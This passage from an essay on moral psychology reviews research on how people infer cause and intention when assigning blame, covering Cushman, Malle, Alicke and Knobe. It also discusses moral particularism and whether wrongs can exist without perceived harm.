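In the fair version of the story, Georgie and Pitt are Mark's least experienced employees and the firm is struggling. Fewer people judge his decision wrong in this version, although the order of events, the means and the side effects are the same. The firm's greater need for profit might affect how people weigh good against bad, but the structure of the action does not reflect that Georgie and Pitt have contributed less.

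The further operations explain the intuition better. If every owner felt free to drop his best workers for a slightly larger profit, employees on short contracts would have little reason to work hard, and most firms would suffer. If Mark, Georgie and Pitt had discussed renewals at the start of the year, they might have agreed that exceptional work would earn one, or at least a bonus and some warning. A reader who imagines such an agreement has reason to think Mark treated them unfairly, even though he broke no promise.

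## How agency and responsibility are perceived, and whether the verdict comes first

Mikhail's steps depend on facts such as what the agent caused, foresaw and intended. Observers usually have to infer these facts. Many psychologists think people do this first and then condemn the agent according to what they find. Others think people often start by disliking what happened, or the person who did it, and therefore see more causation and intention than they otherwise would.

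Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (*Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, 2012) call these "blame-late" and "blame-early" models. The difference matters because a basic perception has to help produce the verdict. If people see Mark as meaning to hurt his employees only because they have already condemned him, their perception of his intention doesn't explain why they condemned him.

### What the agent believed, wanted and caused

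*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and lose control on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. Under Massachusetts law, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced at least two and a half years in prison. Their actions seem equally wrong, but few people would give them the same punishment.

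To find out why, Cushman varied three facts independently in eight settings. In one of them, Jenny is in a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either believes the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or believes it won't. The partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. This gives eight versions, including an odd one in which Jenny wants to burn her partner and does so, even though she believed she wouldn't.

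Each participant read eight stories online and answered the same question about each one. The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each fact accounts for. Combinations of facts and random error account for the rest.

| Question (160 participants each) | Belief that the act would do harm | Desire to do harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
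| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In Cushman's study, whether anyone got hurt made almost no difference to how wrong or impermissible the act seemed, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Kupfer et al.'s (2026) review, in *Mental states*, still describes judgments of wrongness as depending little on whether anyone got hurt. Wrongness and permissibility look nearly identical in Cushman's results, perhaps for the reasons Malle gave, since Cushman asked about acts already performed and used rating scales.

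Belief mattered more than desire for all four questions. Cushman finds this intuitive. If I serve a guest a cake that I believe is poisoned, I do something wrong even if I wish the guest no harm, but I don't if I merely hope the cake is poisoned without believing it is. He adds that participants may have inferred desires from beliefs and vice versa, so the two columns may not be fully separate.

*Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) later added judgments of character, which depend mostly on desires. If a man has wished for years that his elderly neighbour would die of a heart attack, he has done nothing wrong, but we think worse of him. Cushman suggests that judgments of character help us choose whom to trust, while punishment teaches people to behave better. An observer could likewise think Mark cold without thinking he did anything wrong when he let the two contracts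 lapse.

### An attempted poisoning

Cushman's participants blamed people for attempts that did no harm, so he suspected that people assign blame through two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider the agent's mental state. Many earlier theorists had assumed a single process, in which people first ask whether someone caused harm and only then consider what that person had in mind. On this view, harmless attempts should attract no blame.

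He tested this by changing the harmless versions of the stories. Jenny's partner still lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up another hot piece and gets burned. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this version than when the partner escaped unhurt. Whether she caused the burn now accounted for 56% of the variation in blame, and her belief for only 25%. Ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

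In a further experiment, a runner named Brown is sure that his rival, Smith, is fatally allergic to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith isn't allergic to them, and in one version he finishes the salad unharmed. In the other, the salad also happens to contain hazelnuts, which he is allergic to, and he dies. 19.5% of participants thought Brown deserved no prison time when Smith lived, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed him. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Participants who gave Brown a prison sentence chose similar ones in both versions.

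Cushman calls this "blame blocking". In his explanation, when Smith dies, people look for a cause and find the hazelnuts, and some never consider Brown's plan. There may be a simpler explanation. Participants had to imagine that they were on a jury in the case against Brown. Because Smith died, some may have assumed that the charge was murder, of which Brown is innocent. Cushman says that the finding needs testing with other stories.

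In both the one-process and two-process accounts, perceptions of cause and intention come before blame. Cushman and Young (2011) give further evidence for this order. People judge killing to be worse than letting someone die, and harm used as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. Cushman and Young found that these contrasts also affect non-moral judgments of cause and intention, which appear to explain much of the moral difference. An act seems worse than an omission mainly because the agent seems to be more of a cause of the harm. If so, people may not need special moral rules to draw the distinctions that Mikhail describes.

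### A path to blame

Cushman's experiments don't explain why people blame some accidents more than others, or why killing in self-defence attracts less blame than killing for money. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) addresses both questions with its path model. The paper replaces the ambiguous word "responsibility" with several more precise concepts.

A person first notices that something has violated a norm, which is relatively easy. Even people with psychopathy, who respond little to others' distress, can recognize violations and tell different kinds apart.

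The observer then considers whether somebody caused the event. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. To be blamed, the agent must also be able to understand norms and control their behaviour, which excludes infants and people with certain illnesses. Cushman gives the example of someone whose brain tumour produces an overwhelming urge to commit violence. This person may plan an attack and want to carry it out, but still seems less responsible, perhaps because we see the tumour as the cause.

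If an agent caused the event, the observer considers whether it was intentional. If it was, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Acting to protect others can justify an act that would otherwise deserve blame, while acting out of selfishness or revenge increases the blame. If the event was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and then whether the agent had the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it. Researchers have seldom tested the role of obligation directly, but Hamilton (1986) reported that people high in a hierarchy have stronger duties to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur.

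The table compares two versions of Mark's case. In the middle column, he decides to let Georgie and Pitt go, and in the right-hand column, faulty software lets their contracts lapse while he is in hospital.

| Step | Mark chooses not to renew | The software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Norm violation | Two excellent workers lose their jobs for a small gain | Two excellent workers lose their jobs by mistake |
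| Cause | Mark's decision | The fault, and perhaps Mark's failure to check the software |
| Intention | He meant the contracts to lapse | He meant to renew them |
| Reasons | A slightly larger profit | Not relevant |
| Obligation to prevent | Not relevant | The owner should make sure that renewals go through |
| Capacity to prevent | Not relevant | Little from a hospital bed, but more if he had ignored a warning the week before |
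| Likely blame | A good deal, if profit seems a poor reason | Little, unless he had ignored a warning |

If the firm is struggling, Mark has a better reason and should attract less blame. But someone who thinks an owner may always let a fixed-term contract run out will stop at the first step, because they see no violation to explain.

The path model therefore adds to the accounts based on harm, unfairness or several moral concerns more than it competes with them. Malle and colleagues mention several theories of which norms people hold but don't choose between them. Some later steps on the path involve moral judgment, because people rely on norms to decide whether a reason justifies an act or whether somebody had an obligation. Cause and intention are the best candidates for basic perceptions here, since people can often recognize them without first making a moral judgment.

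### Do people follow the path?

Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle gave people brief reports of norm violations and let them ask questions before deciding who or what was to blame. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked what had caused it. Those who knew that someone had caused it asked whether the act was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked about reasons. When the event was unintentional, people often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but they also asked about background details and other people who might have been involved.

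In a second version, participants could accept or refuse different kinds of information. They were quickest and most likely to accept the kind that came next on the path, even with only two seconds to decide. This suggests that the order doesn't depend on slow reflection.

Andrew Monroe and Malle tested the division between the two branches. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, and said how much they blamed him. Most people take this to be an accident. Participants then learned either that Eric could have prevented it or that he had a reason for doing it. They took longer to revise their judgments after hearing a reason, presumably because they had to reconsider whether he had acted intentionally. They were slower even when most of the stories switched branches in this way, so surprise alone doesn't explain the delay.

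These experiments show that people look for information in a sensible order when some of it is missing, but they reveal less about cases where everything is obvious at once. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a pedestrian, briefly hold a wallet and run off doesn't need to consider cause, intention and reasons one by one. Malle and colleagues allow for such shortcuts and think they may explain why many moral judgments feel immediate.

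### The driver with the cocaine

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who had an accident while speeding. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide a gift for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine judged him to be more of a cause of the accident. It isn't obvious why his reason for hurrying should affect this judgment, since it doesn't change how quickly the car can stop.

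Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, explains such results with a model based on personal control. Much as in the path model, people consider whether the agent acted freely and on purpose, whether the behaviour caused the harm, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw it. But Alicke thinks people also react quickly and largely unconsciously to what happened and to those involved, including to irrelevant matters such as a person's looks, reputation or social group.

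When such a reaction is negative, people tend to look for ways to confirm that the person is to blame. They may exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence than usual, or search for facts that support the blame. Alicke calls this "blame validation". He thinks that blame is the default and that people often allow too little for mitigating circumstances. An observer who instantly dislikes Mark as a greedy boss might conclude that he wanted Georgie and Pitt to suffer, though nothing in the story suggests it.

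Alicke accepts that people also weigh the evidence deliberately, which makes his model realistic but hard to test. Guglielmo points out that a diagram of the model connects quick reactions, perceptions of cause and mental state, and blame in every possible way, so almost any pattern of correlations would fit it.

Guglielmo therefore looks for a direct effect of quick reactions on blame that doesn't pass through perceptions of the agent's conduct. In four studies by Mazzocco and colleagues (2004), a man shoots an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. People blamed him more when he had killed the boyfriend, mainly because they thought he had been more negligent. The indirect effect through negligence was significant in all four studies, with an average correlation of 0.42. The direct effect was significant in only one and averaged 0.17.

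This counts against a simple version of Alicke's model, in which people decide on blame first and invent the negligence afterwards. Dislike of the outcome may still have made the man seem more negligent, which would also be a distortion. Studies with a comparison group that didn't learn who the victim was are more informative. Compared with this group, people who learned that the victim was the boyfriend typically didn't assign significantly more blame, but those who learned that he was a criminal assigned less. This isn't what one would expect if people were looking for someone to blame, but it does suggest that their opinion of a victim can affect how they judge the person who shot him.

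### The chairman and the environment

The best-known evidence that moral judgment affects perceived intention comes from an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Participants read about a company chairman who adopts a programme that will increase profits. In one version the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. In both, the chairman says that he doesn't care at all about that effect. Most people say that the first chairman harmed the environment intentionally but that the second didn't help it intentionally.

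This is called the side-effect effect. Guglielmo reports that it has appeared in people of different ages and with different stories, so the effect is hardly in doubt. It also extends beyond the word "intentionally", since people are more likely to say that the chairman who does harm knew about the outcome, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) makes a similar claim about causation.

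Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, not that people distort the facts to justify their anger. He therefore expects a calm observer to answer the same way. This is a deeper challenge than Alicke's because careful observers could try to correct a bias, but they couldn't remove moral judgment from the perception of intention if it were part of the concept.

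Guglielmo gives several reasons to doubt Knobe's explanation. The two chairmen use the same words but reveal different attitudes. We expect people to avoid doing harm, so someone who doesn't care about doing it seems willing to accept it, whereas someone who doesn't care about doing good doesn't seem to welcome it. When researchers made the first chairman more reluctant and the second more enthusiastic, people judged the two outcomes equally intentional. People also rarely chose "intentionally" when they could choose other descriptions. They preferred to say that the chairman had knowingly brought about the outcome, and did so equally often in both versions.

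In a variation by Knobe, the side effect of the chairman's decision either breaks a Nazi law, which is good, or complies with it, which is bad. Breaking the law seemed intentional to 81% of participants, but complying with it seemed intentional to only 30%. If badness made side effects seem intentional, these percentages should have been reversed. People apparently respond to the breaking of a norm, even one they despise. Other studies found a similar pattern for trivial norms, such as a dress code.

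The Nazi-law result is strong evidence that a moral verdict doesn't produce the effect, but people still seem to use norms when they decide what someone did intentionally. This is consistent with the path model, in which people notice the violation first. It also means that two observers who disagree about the norm may disagree about the intention. For example, Mark knows that Georgie and Pitt will be upset, and their distress doesn't increase his profits. Someone who thinks he owes them loyalty may say that he hurt them intentionally, while someone who thinks he owes them only their wages may say that he just let two contracts run out.

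### Bias or evidence?

Malle and colleagues reply to Alicke that much of what looks like bias may be reasonable inference. People may assume that a man with cocaine to hide drives faster and less attentively than one with a present to hide, and Alicke's experiment didn't measure whether they assumed this. Guglielmo adds that American rules of evidence make a similar distinction. Prosecutors can't use a defendant's other misdeeds as direct evidence of guilt, but they may use them to show motive, intent or knowledge.

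Nadler and McDonnell (2012) show how far such effects can go and how hard they are to interpret. In their scenario, oxygen tanks in a man's shed explode and kill a teenager. People blamed a seller of medical equipment less than a football coach who illegally gave the oxygen to his players, but more than a father who needed it for his sick daughter. A simple desire to blame would not explain the leniency towards the father. It seems more plausible that people drew conclusions about the man from his reasons, good or bad, for having the oxygen.

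The best evidence for Malle's side comes from experiments in which people revise their judgments. In four studies, Monroe and Malle asked participants how much they blamed someone, then gave them new facts about the person's intention, reasons or ability to prevent the event. Participants raised and lowered their ratings by similar amounts. If they had wanted to blame, they should have raised their ratings more readily than they lowered them. On average, their revised ratings also matched those of a group that had received all the facts at once, so their first impressions had no detectable effect on their revised ratings.

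Malle and colleagues offer a social explanation for this. People can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but someone who accuses another person has to be able to say why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that because unfounded accusations are harmful, communities expect people to support accusations with evidence, and that this pressure affects how people think about blame in private.

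The revision studies probably show people at their fairest, because participants judged strangers such as Eric, with whom they had no quarrel, and were told the new facts explicitly. People have more room for bias when they judge a rival or have only hints about what that rival knew. Malle concedes that bias can enter at several points, especially when people imagine what someone could have known or done differently. He also thinks the most direct test would measure people's first reactions separately from blame, then track how their perceptions of cause and intention develop.

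The order may vary between judgments, and even within a single one. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, Spellman suggests that the influence may run in both directions, repeatedly, as people think about what caused an event and what might have happened instead. A reader might first dislike Mark's decision, then wonder what he was trying to achieve, and dislike it less after learning that the firm was in trouble. This seems the most likely account of ambiguous cases, while the revision studies suggest that clear facts can overcome a first reaction.

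### Cause and intention as inputs

To predict verdicts from a few perceptions, we need to know whether those perceptions are independent of the verdict. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes models that convert external features of a case, such as harm, causation and intention, into a judgment. In one task, participants judge people who chose to give someone else extra electric shocks for extra money. The experimenters set the number of shocks and the amount of money, so participants' anger can't change either.

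Ratings, by contrast, can depend on a verdict the reader has already reached. Suppose half the readers of Mark's story condemn him because they think hard work should earn a new contract, and the other half don't condemn him. His critics then rate how much he meant to hurt Georgie and Pitt as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others rate it as 2, purely because of what they already think of him. A model that predicts the verdict from these ratings would be right every time and would give intention a large weight, even though intention played no part in the verdict.

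Perceived harm has the same problem. Ames and Fiske (2013) found that people judged intentional harms to be greater than unintentional ones with the same consequences, and attributed this to a motive to blame. Malle and colleagues doubt that participants saw the harms as equal, since deliberate acts usually do more damage and people may reasonably assume that they do. On either explanation, a rating of harm partly reflects what the observer thinks of the agent.

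Changing the facts of the story partly solves this problem. If readers learned that Mark had spent a week trying to find Georgie and Pitt new jobs, most would presumably stop thinking he meant to hurt them. In the imagined example, his critics would still condemn him, because they objected to how he repaid hard work rather than to his intentions.

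## The view that no short list of features fixes the verdict

People who look for basic perceptions usually expect each one to affect verdicts in the same way every time, so that seeming harmful or unfair always counts against an act. Several philosophers and psychologists doubt this. Some think the same feature can count against one act and in favour of another. Others think no finite list could include everything that matters, which is close to Royzman and Borislow's doubts about a common template.

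The philosophers mostly want to know what makes acts right or wrong, not how people judge them. But they support their answers with short cases and expect readers to react as they do, so the cases are also evidence about moral intuitions.

### Seven duties without a formula

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for one's wrongs, return favours, be just, help others, improve oneself and not harm anyone. He called them prima facie duties because each counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* classes this as pluralism about obligations, a separate issue from how many kinds of thing are good.

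These duties can conflict. Suppose Mark has promised Georgie and Pitt's jobs to two people he once dismissed unfairly. Gratitude for Georgie and Pitt's hard work counts in favour of renewing their contracts, while the promise and the duty to make up for a past wrong count against it. Ross gave no formula for such cases. Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons* that a pluralist of this kind can't have one, because rules that settled every conflict could be combined with the duties into a single master principle. Someone has to judge in each case which duty matters more.

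Ross did think that each duty always counts in the same direction. Having promised to do something, for example, is always some reason to do it.

### When a feature changes direction

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects this regularity. Particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Dancy bases it on what he calls the holism of reasons, the idea that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer any reason, even an outweighed one,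 to believe it is red.

The lecture handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) collects several of Dancy's moral cases. There is often a reason to do something that would give someone pleasure, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure makes the act worse. You usually have a reason to return a borrowed book to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library.

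Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that particularism has to be more than the platitude that circumstances alter cases. An example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) shows the difference. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and think it was right. Finally, we hear that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. The verdict changes twice, but the broken promise may have counted against the act throughout, with other facts sometimes outweighing it. To support particularism, Dancy needs cases where the same feature counts against one act but in favor of another.

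In the contracts case, Georgie and Pitt's hard work counts in favour of renewing their contracts. But suppose they had worked just as hard at cheating elderly customers, and this was why the firm did so well. Then the harder they worked, the more reason Mark would have to let them go.

The handout describes three ways to resist such examples. One is to deny the intuition. A utilitarian might say that Joe's pleasure does count in favour of squishing the worms, and that we are reacting instead to his character. Another is to distinguish basic reasons from those that depend on them, and claim that only the basic ones are constant. The most promising is to say that Dancy has described only part of the reason. The full reason in favour of Georgie and Pitt would then be honest hard work, which always counts the same way.

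Dancy replies that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be one. If Georgie and Pitt had made Mark promise to renew their contracts by threatening to leak his customers' data, the promise would give him no reason to renew them. Dancy calls the absence of a threat an enabling condition, rather than a reason to keep the promise. He adds that once we start including such conditions in the reason, there is no obvious place to stop. A reply in the handout is that it is difficult to think of more than three or four conditions for any of his cases. If that is right, a psychologist who wanted to predict verdicts could record the conditions along with the reasons.

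Roger Crisp's reply is more relevant to basic perceptions. He accepts that plain facts can count either way, but holds that being honest, just or generous always counts in favour of an act. On his view, hard work can count for or against the two employees in the contracts case, but what they deserve always counts in the same direction. Dancy rejects this too. He says it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to do it. An experiment could test whether people who knew what the man was doing would still see this as considerate. If they wouldn't, the appraisal would have changed along with the verdict, as Crisp would expect. Dancy's cases are therefore good evidence against a short list of plain facts with constant effects, but weaker evidence against a short list of appraisals.

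### Whether there is a pattern to learn

John McDowell raises a different doubt. He thinks a person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016), rather than by applying universal principles. The acts that such people group under a moral concept may have nothing in common that anyone could identify without using that concept, a claim philosophers call "shapelessness".

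Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of a grown man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as piety.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and can then apply them to new cases. They think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, which learners pick up even if they can't describe it. The pattern need not be a single common feature. As Ludwig Wittgenstein observed, there seems to be no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities. Tsu explains the reply with four imaginary games. The first and second share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth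 share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3, and a learner could pick up that pattern.

They also argue that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like. For example, defenders of abortion who oppose infanticide have to explain the difference between the two. If wrong acts were a random collection, it would be hard to believe that people could apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently.

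Tsu describes four answers to the argument from learning. Jay Garfield points out that a very complicated pattern would be hard to learn, and hardly anyone has tried to write one down for "game". Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people learn concepts from features of typical examples. This would explain why they recognize that a robin is a bird faster than they recognize that a penguin is. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and learn when to set them aside. McDowell would say that people learn moral words by coming to share a community's interests, feelings and sense of what matters.

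Rosch's and Horty's accounts show how people could learn the word "wrong" even if no feature was common to all wrongs. But typical features and defaults are also regularities, so these accounts challenge the search for an exceptionless definition much more than the attempt to predict most verdicts from a few perceptions. Gray's group already compares immoral acts to dogs, some of which are more typical than others. McDowell's answer is more radical, although sharing a community's sense of what matters might consist partly in finding the same things cruel or unfair.

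Shapelessness can also be a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that the meaning of a moral word doesn't include a pattern in non-moral terms, though someone who studied the acts it applies to might still discover one. The strong claim is that no such pattern exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that thinking about concepts is not enough to establish the strong claim. Even if it were true, it would only rule out lists made up entirely of non-moral features, such as pain, cause and intention. A list that included unfairness would still be possible, because unfairness is a moral concept.

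### No finite list, or no fixed weights?

The claim that no finite list is complete is much stronger than the claim that no list has fixed weights. A feature can change direction in a regular way. Suppose a formula multiplies hard work by +1 if the work was honest and by −1 if it was dishonest. Georgie and Pitt's effort then counts for them if it was honest and against them if it wasn't, although the formula never changes. Models with interacting features work this way. Holism therefore doesn't rule out that verdicts follow from a short list.

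The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse. The last column gives evidence that would count against each one.

| Claim | Held by | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list is enough and each item always counts in the same direction, but no formula weighs them | Ross | An item that changes direction, or a formula that settles new conflicts as good judges do |
| A finite list is enough, although items can change direction under a finite number of conditions | Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge | Changes of direction that keep requiring new conditions |
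| No finite set of exceptionless principles is enough | Many particularists | A short set of principles that keeps giving the right verdict in new cases chosen by its critics |
| Moral thought doesn't depend on principles, whether or not there are any | Dancy in his later work | Signs that people can judge unfamiliar cases well only if they grasp principles, perhaps unconsciously |

McKeever and Ridge argue that people with good moral judgment can handle many kinds of new cases, which would be impossible unless the reasons and the conditions that affect them were finite in number and worked in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objects that this overestimates moral judgment, since people may judge familiar kinds of cases well and fail in very strange ones. This seems true of most of us, so agreement about ordinary thefts and broken promises is weak evidence that a list is complete.

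Berker makes a different objection to the third claim. Particularists think that plain facts give rise to reasons and that reasons together determine whether an act is right, but that neither step follows any rule that could be written down. Berker argues that it is then unclear what they mean when they say that a feature "counts in favour" of an act. Psychologists would face a similar difficulty. If unfairness affected every verdict differently, and combined with other features differently each time, no experiment could show that it had affected a verdict at all. Berker finds it hard to interpret the fourth claim in a way that isn't obviously false, equivalent to the third, or so weak that nearly everyone could accept it.

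A list may also look complete only because researchers have chosen a narrow range of cases. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, warn against defining morality in advance in terms of welfare, rights and justice. They describe a left-wing radical in 20th-century Spain who keeps his hat on as the Eucharist passes in a procession. Believers see this as a moral offence, whether or not it fits a psychologist's definition. The authors think people have many such concerns, some of them perhaps arbitrary. This is a good reason to study a wide range of cases, but the perceptions behind the verdicts may not be arbitrary even if the forbidden acts are. Believers may perceive disrespect in the man who keeps his hat on, as they may in a pupil who insults a teacher.

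### Moral judgment as categorization

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, give a psychological reason for doubting that moral judgment has a common core. They argue that people classify acts as right or wrong the way they classify anything else, as part of whatever they are trying to do at the time.

Proponents of this view compare the category of wrong acts to the category "things to pack into a suitcase". A toothbrush and a clean shirt have little in common except that someone planning a trip would pack both. People who travel often can form this category quickly because they have had practice. Likewise, people learn to treat certain acts as wrong, and each time they do so in a suitable context, the classification becomes more automatic. After enough practice, it feels like an intuition.

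In this account, general concerns form after verdicts about particular kinds of acts. A child may learn that hitting people is wrong and that kicking them is wrong, and then group the two together as hurting people. If the child also learns not to hurt animals, the category may widen to inflicting harm. Perceiving an act as harmful would then depend partly on earlier verdicts, so harm would not be a basic perception.

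McHugh and colleagues expect classifications to be stable when people have made them often and consistently, and to be hard to shake when people have made them in many different social settings. They also make more specific predictions:

- People will be more lenient towards a close friend who steals office equipment than towards a colleague who does the same, and they will condemn the friend's action more than the friend. If they keep excusing the friend, they will eventually mind this kind of theft less in general.
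- When they judge strangers, people will focus on the person more than the action, especially if they expect to meet that person again.
- Which wrongs seem typical will depend on what people are doing. A professor who is marking essays may see copying as a typical wrong, but may be indifferent to it when worrying about colleagues' insecure contracts.
- People are more willing to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge when they read about it in a foreign language. This effect will be smaller for those who have lived with the language, because it no longer feels like a new context.

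McHugh and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged those close to them more leniently. But Linke's experiment with the stolen clothing suggests that this leniency may depend on whether researchers ask how bad an act was or how wrong it was.

Sensitivity to context doesn't by itself rule out a short list of perceptions. McHugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that it was well worn. The sentence changed which property came to mind, but basketballs float in either case. Similarly, marking essays might make a professor more alert to dishonesty without adding to the list of features that can make an act seem wrong.

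Their evidence against Gray's theory has a similar limit. In two studies totaling 613 participants, only 50% said it was wrong for two people to take part in an activity that might harm either of them. This is a problem for the view that perceived harm is enough to make an act seem wrong, but not for Kürthy and Sousa's view, since neither person is treating the other unjustly.

A better test concerns which wrongs seem typical. Gray's group explains typicality by resemblance to dyadic harm, whereas McHugh and colleagues explain it by how often and how consistently people have classed an act as wrong. To compare these explanations, researchers would need equally severe acts that differ in how often people condemn them. McHugh and colleagues admit that this will be difficult, because people tend to condemn severe acts consistently.

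McHugh and colleagues also admit that nobody can know a person's complete history of learning. This makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always suppose that some past experience explains a verdict. The theory also doesn't directly predict that harm used as a means seems worse than harm caused as a side effect. They suggest that people could learn this distinction from others who already make it, but that doesn't explain why those others make it.

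It would count against the theory if harm and unfairness affected verdicts to the same degree whatever people's goals, language or relationship to the wrongdoer. It would also count against it if people readily agreed about acts they had never had a chance to classify. The case of the man who "gished" the little girl offers a little evidence of this second kind, because nobody has learned that gishing is wrong. McHugh and colleagues could reply that everyone has learned what it usually means when someone makes a child cry.

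### Frames in place of values

In *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?*, Bree Beal (2020) argues that moral values can't explain the full range of moral judgments, whether there is one basic value, as monists hold, or several, as pluralists hold. Beal proposes a more basic element, the "ontological frame", which defines subjects, objects and the proper relation between them.

Beal and Gogia (2021), in *Cognition in moral space*, model moral cognition as taking place in a space with a few dimensions, each a morally relevant way of perceiving objects. Each person also has a "morality threshold" that determines what counts as a moral subject or object for them. In their model, verdicts come directly from how people perceive the objects and their relations, without rules or values. Values are only a side effect of this process.

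Suppose, for illustration, that one dimension were how much a being seems able to feel. Foer interviewed two turkey farmers. The one who saw his birds in economic terms might place them below his threshold, while the other would place his birds well above it. They could then disagree about cages even if both said they valued kindness.

Beal and Gogia's model predicts that people's verdicts will change when they frame an object differently, even if their values stay the same. And if values really are side effects, measuring them should add nothing to a prediction once we know how people frame the objects involved. Womick and colleagues found that perceived vulnerability explained political positions beyond what moral foundations explained, which partly fits this prediction. But Beal and Gogia also need the foundations to explain nothing beyond how people perceive the targets. A study that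 measured framing well and still found that values improved the prediction would count against them.

The contracts case presents another difficulty, because the fair and unfair versions involve the same people in the same roles, yet readers judge them differently. Beal and Gogia could say that what Georgie and Pitt have contributed, and how badly the firm needs the money, changes the proper relation between them and Mark. But if "proper" means what Mark owes them, the frame already contains a moral judgment, and Beal and Gogia would need to explain how people arrive at that judgment from perception alone.

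Beal and Gogia are sceptical only about lists of values. Their own model has just a few dimensions, so if it worked, it would reduce moral judgment to a short list of perceptions.

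## Are there wrongs without perceived harm?

Someone who condemned an act while seeing no harm in it would be a counterexample to the harm view. To find such people, psychologists have written stories about acts that offend almost everyone but seem to hurt nobody. At the start of *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt describes a family whose dog was killed by a car in front of their house. They have heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it.

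The most famous of these stories is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are students on holiday in France. One night they have sex, out of curiosity and for fun. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. Both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They never tell anyone, and the secret brings them closer. Readers then say whether what they did was OK.

### Offensive but harmless?

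In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented stories of this kind to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Students at elite universities saw such acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong. Among those who did, feelings about an act predicted verdicts better than ratings of how harmful it was. Haidt adds that opinions varied much more between social classes within a country than between the two countries.

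This is fairly good evidence for pluralism, because the researchers asked about harm instead of assuming there was none. But it doesn't show that the people who condemned the acts saw no harm in them. If they all saw about the same amount, perceived harm would also predict their verdicts poorly.

### Moral dumbfounding

For *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Besides the siblings, the students considered a woman who works in a pathology lab and cooks and eats a piece of a donated human body. Whenever a student condemned an act because of some harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled that harm out.

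At first, 20% of the students said it was OK for the siblings to have sex, and by the end of the interview 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers named this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt thinks a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and people look for reasons only when somebody asks for them.

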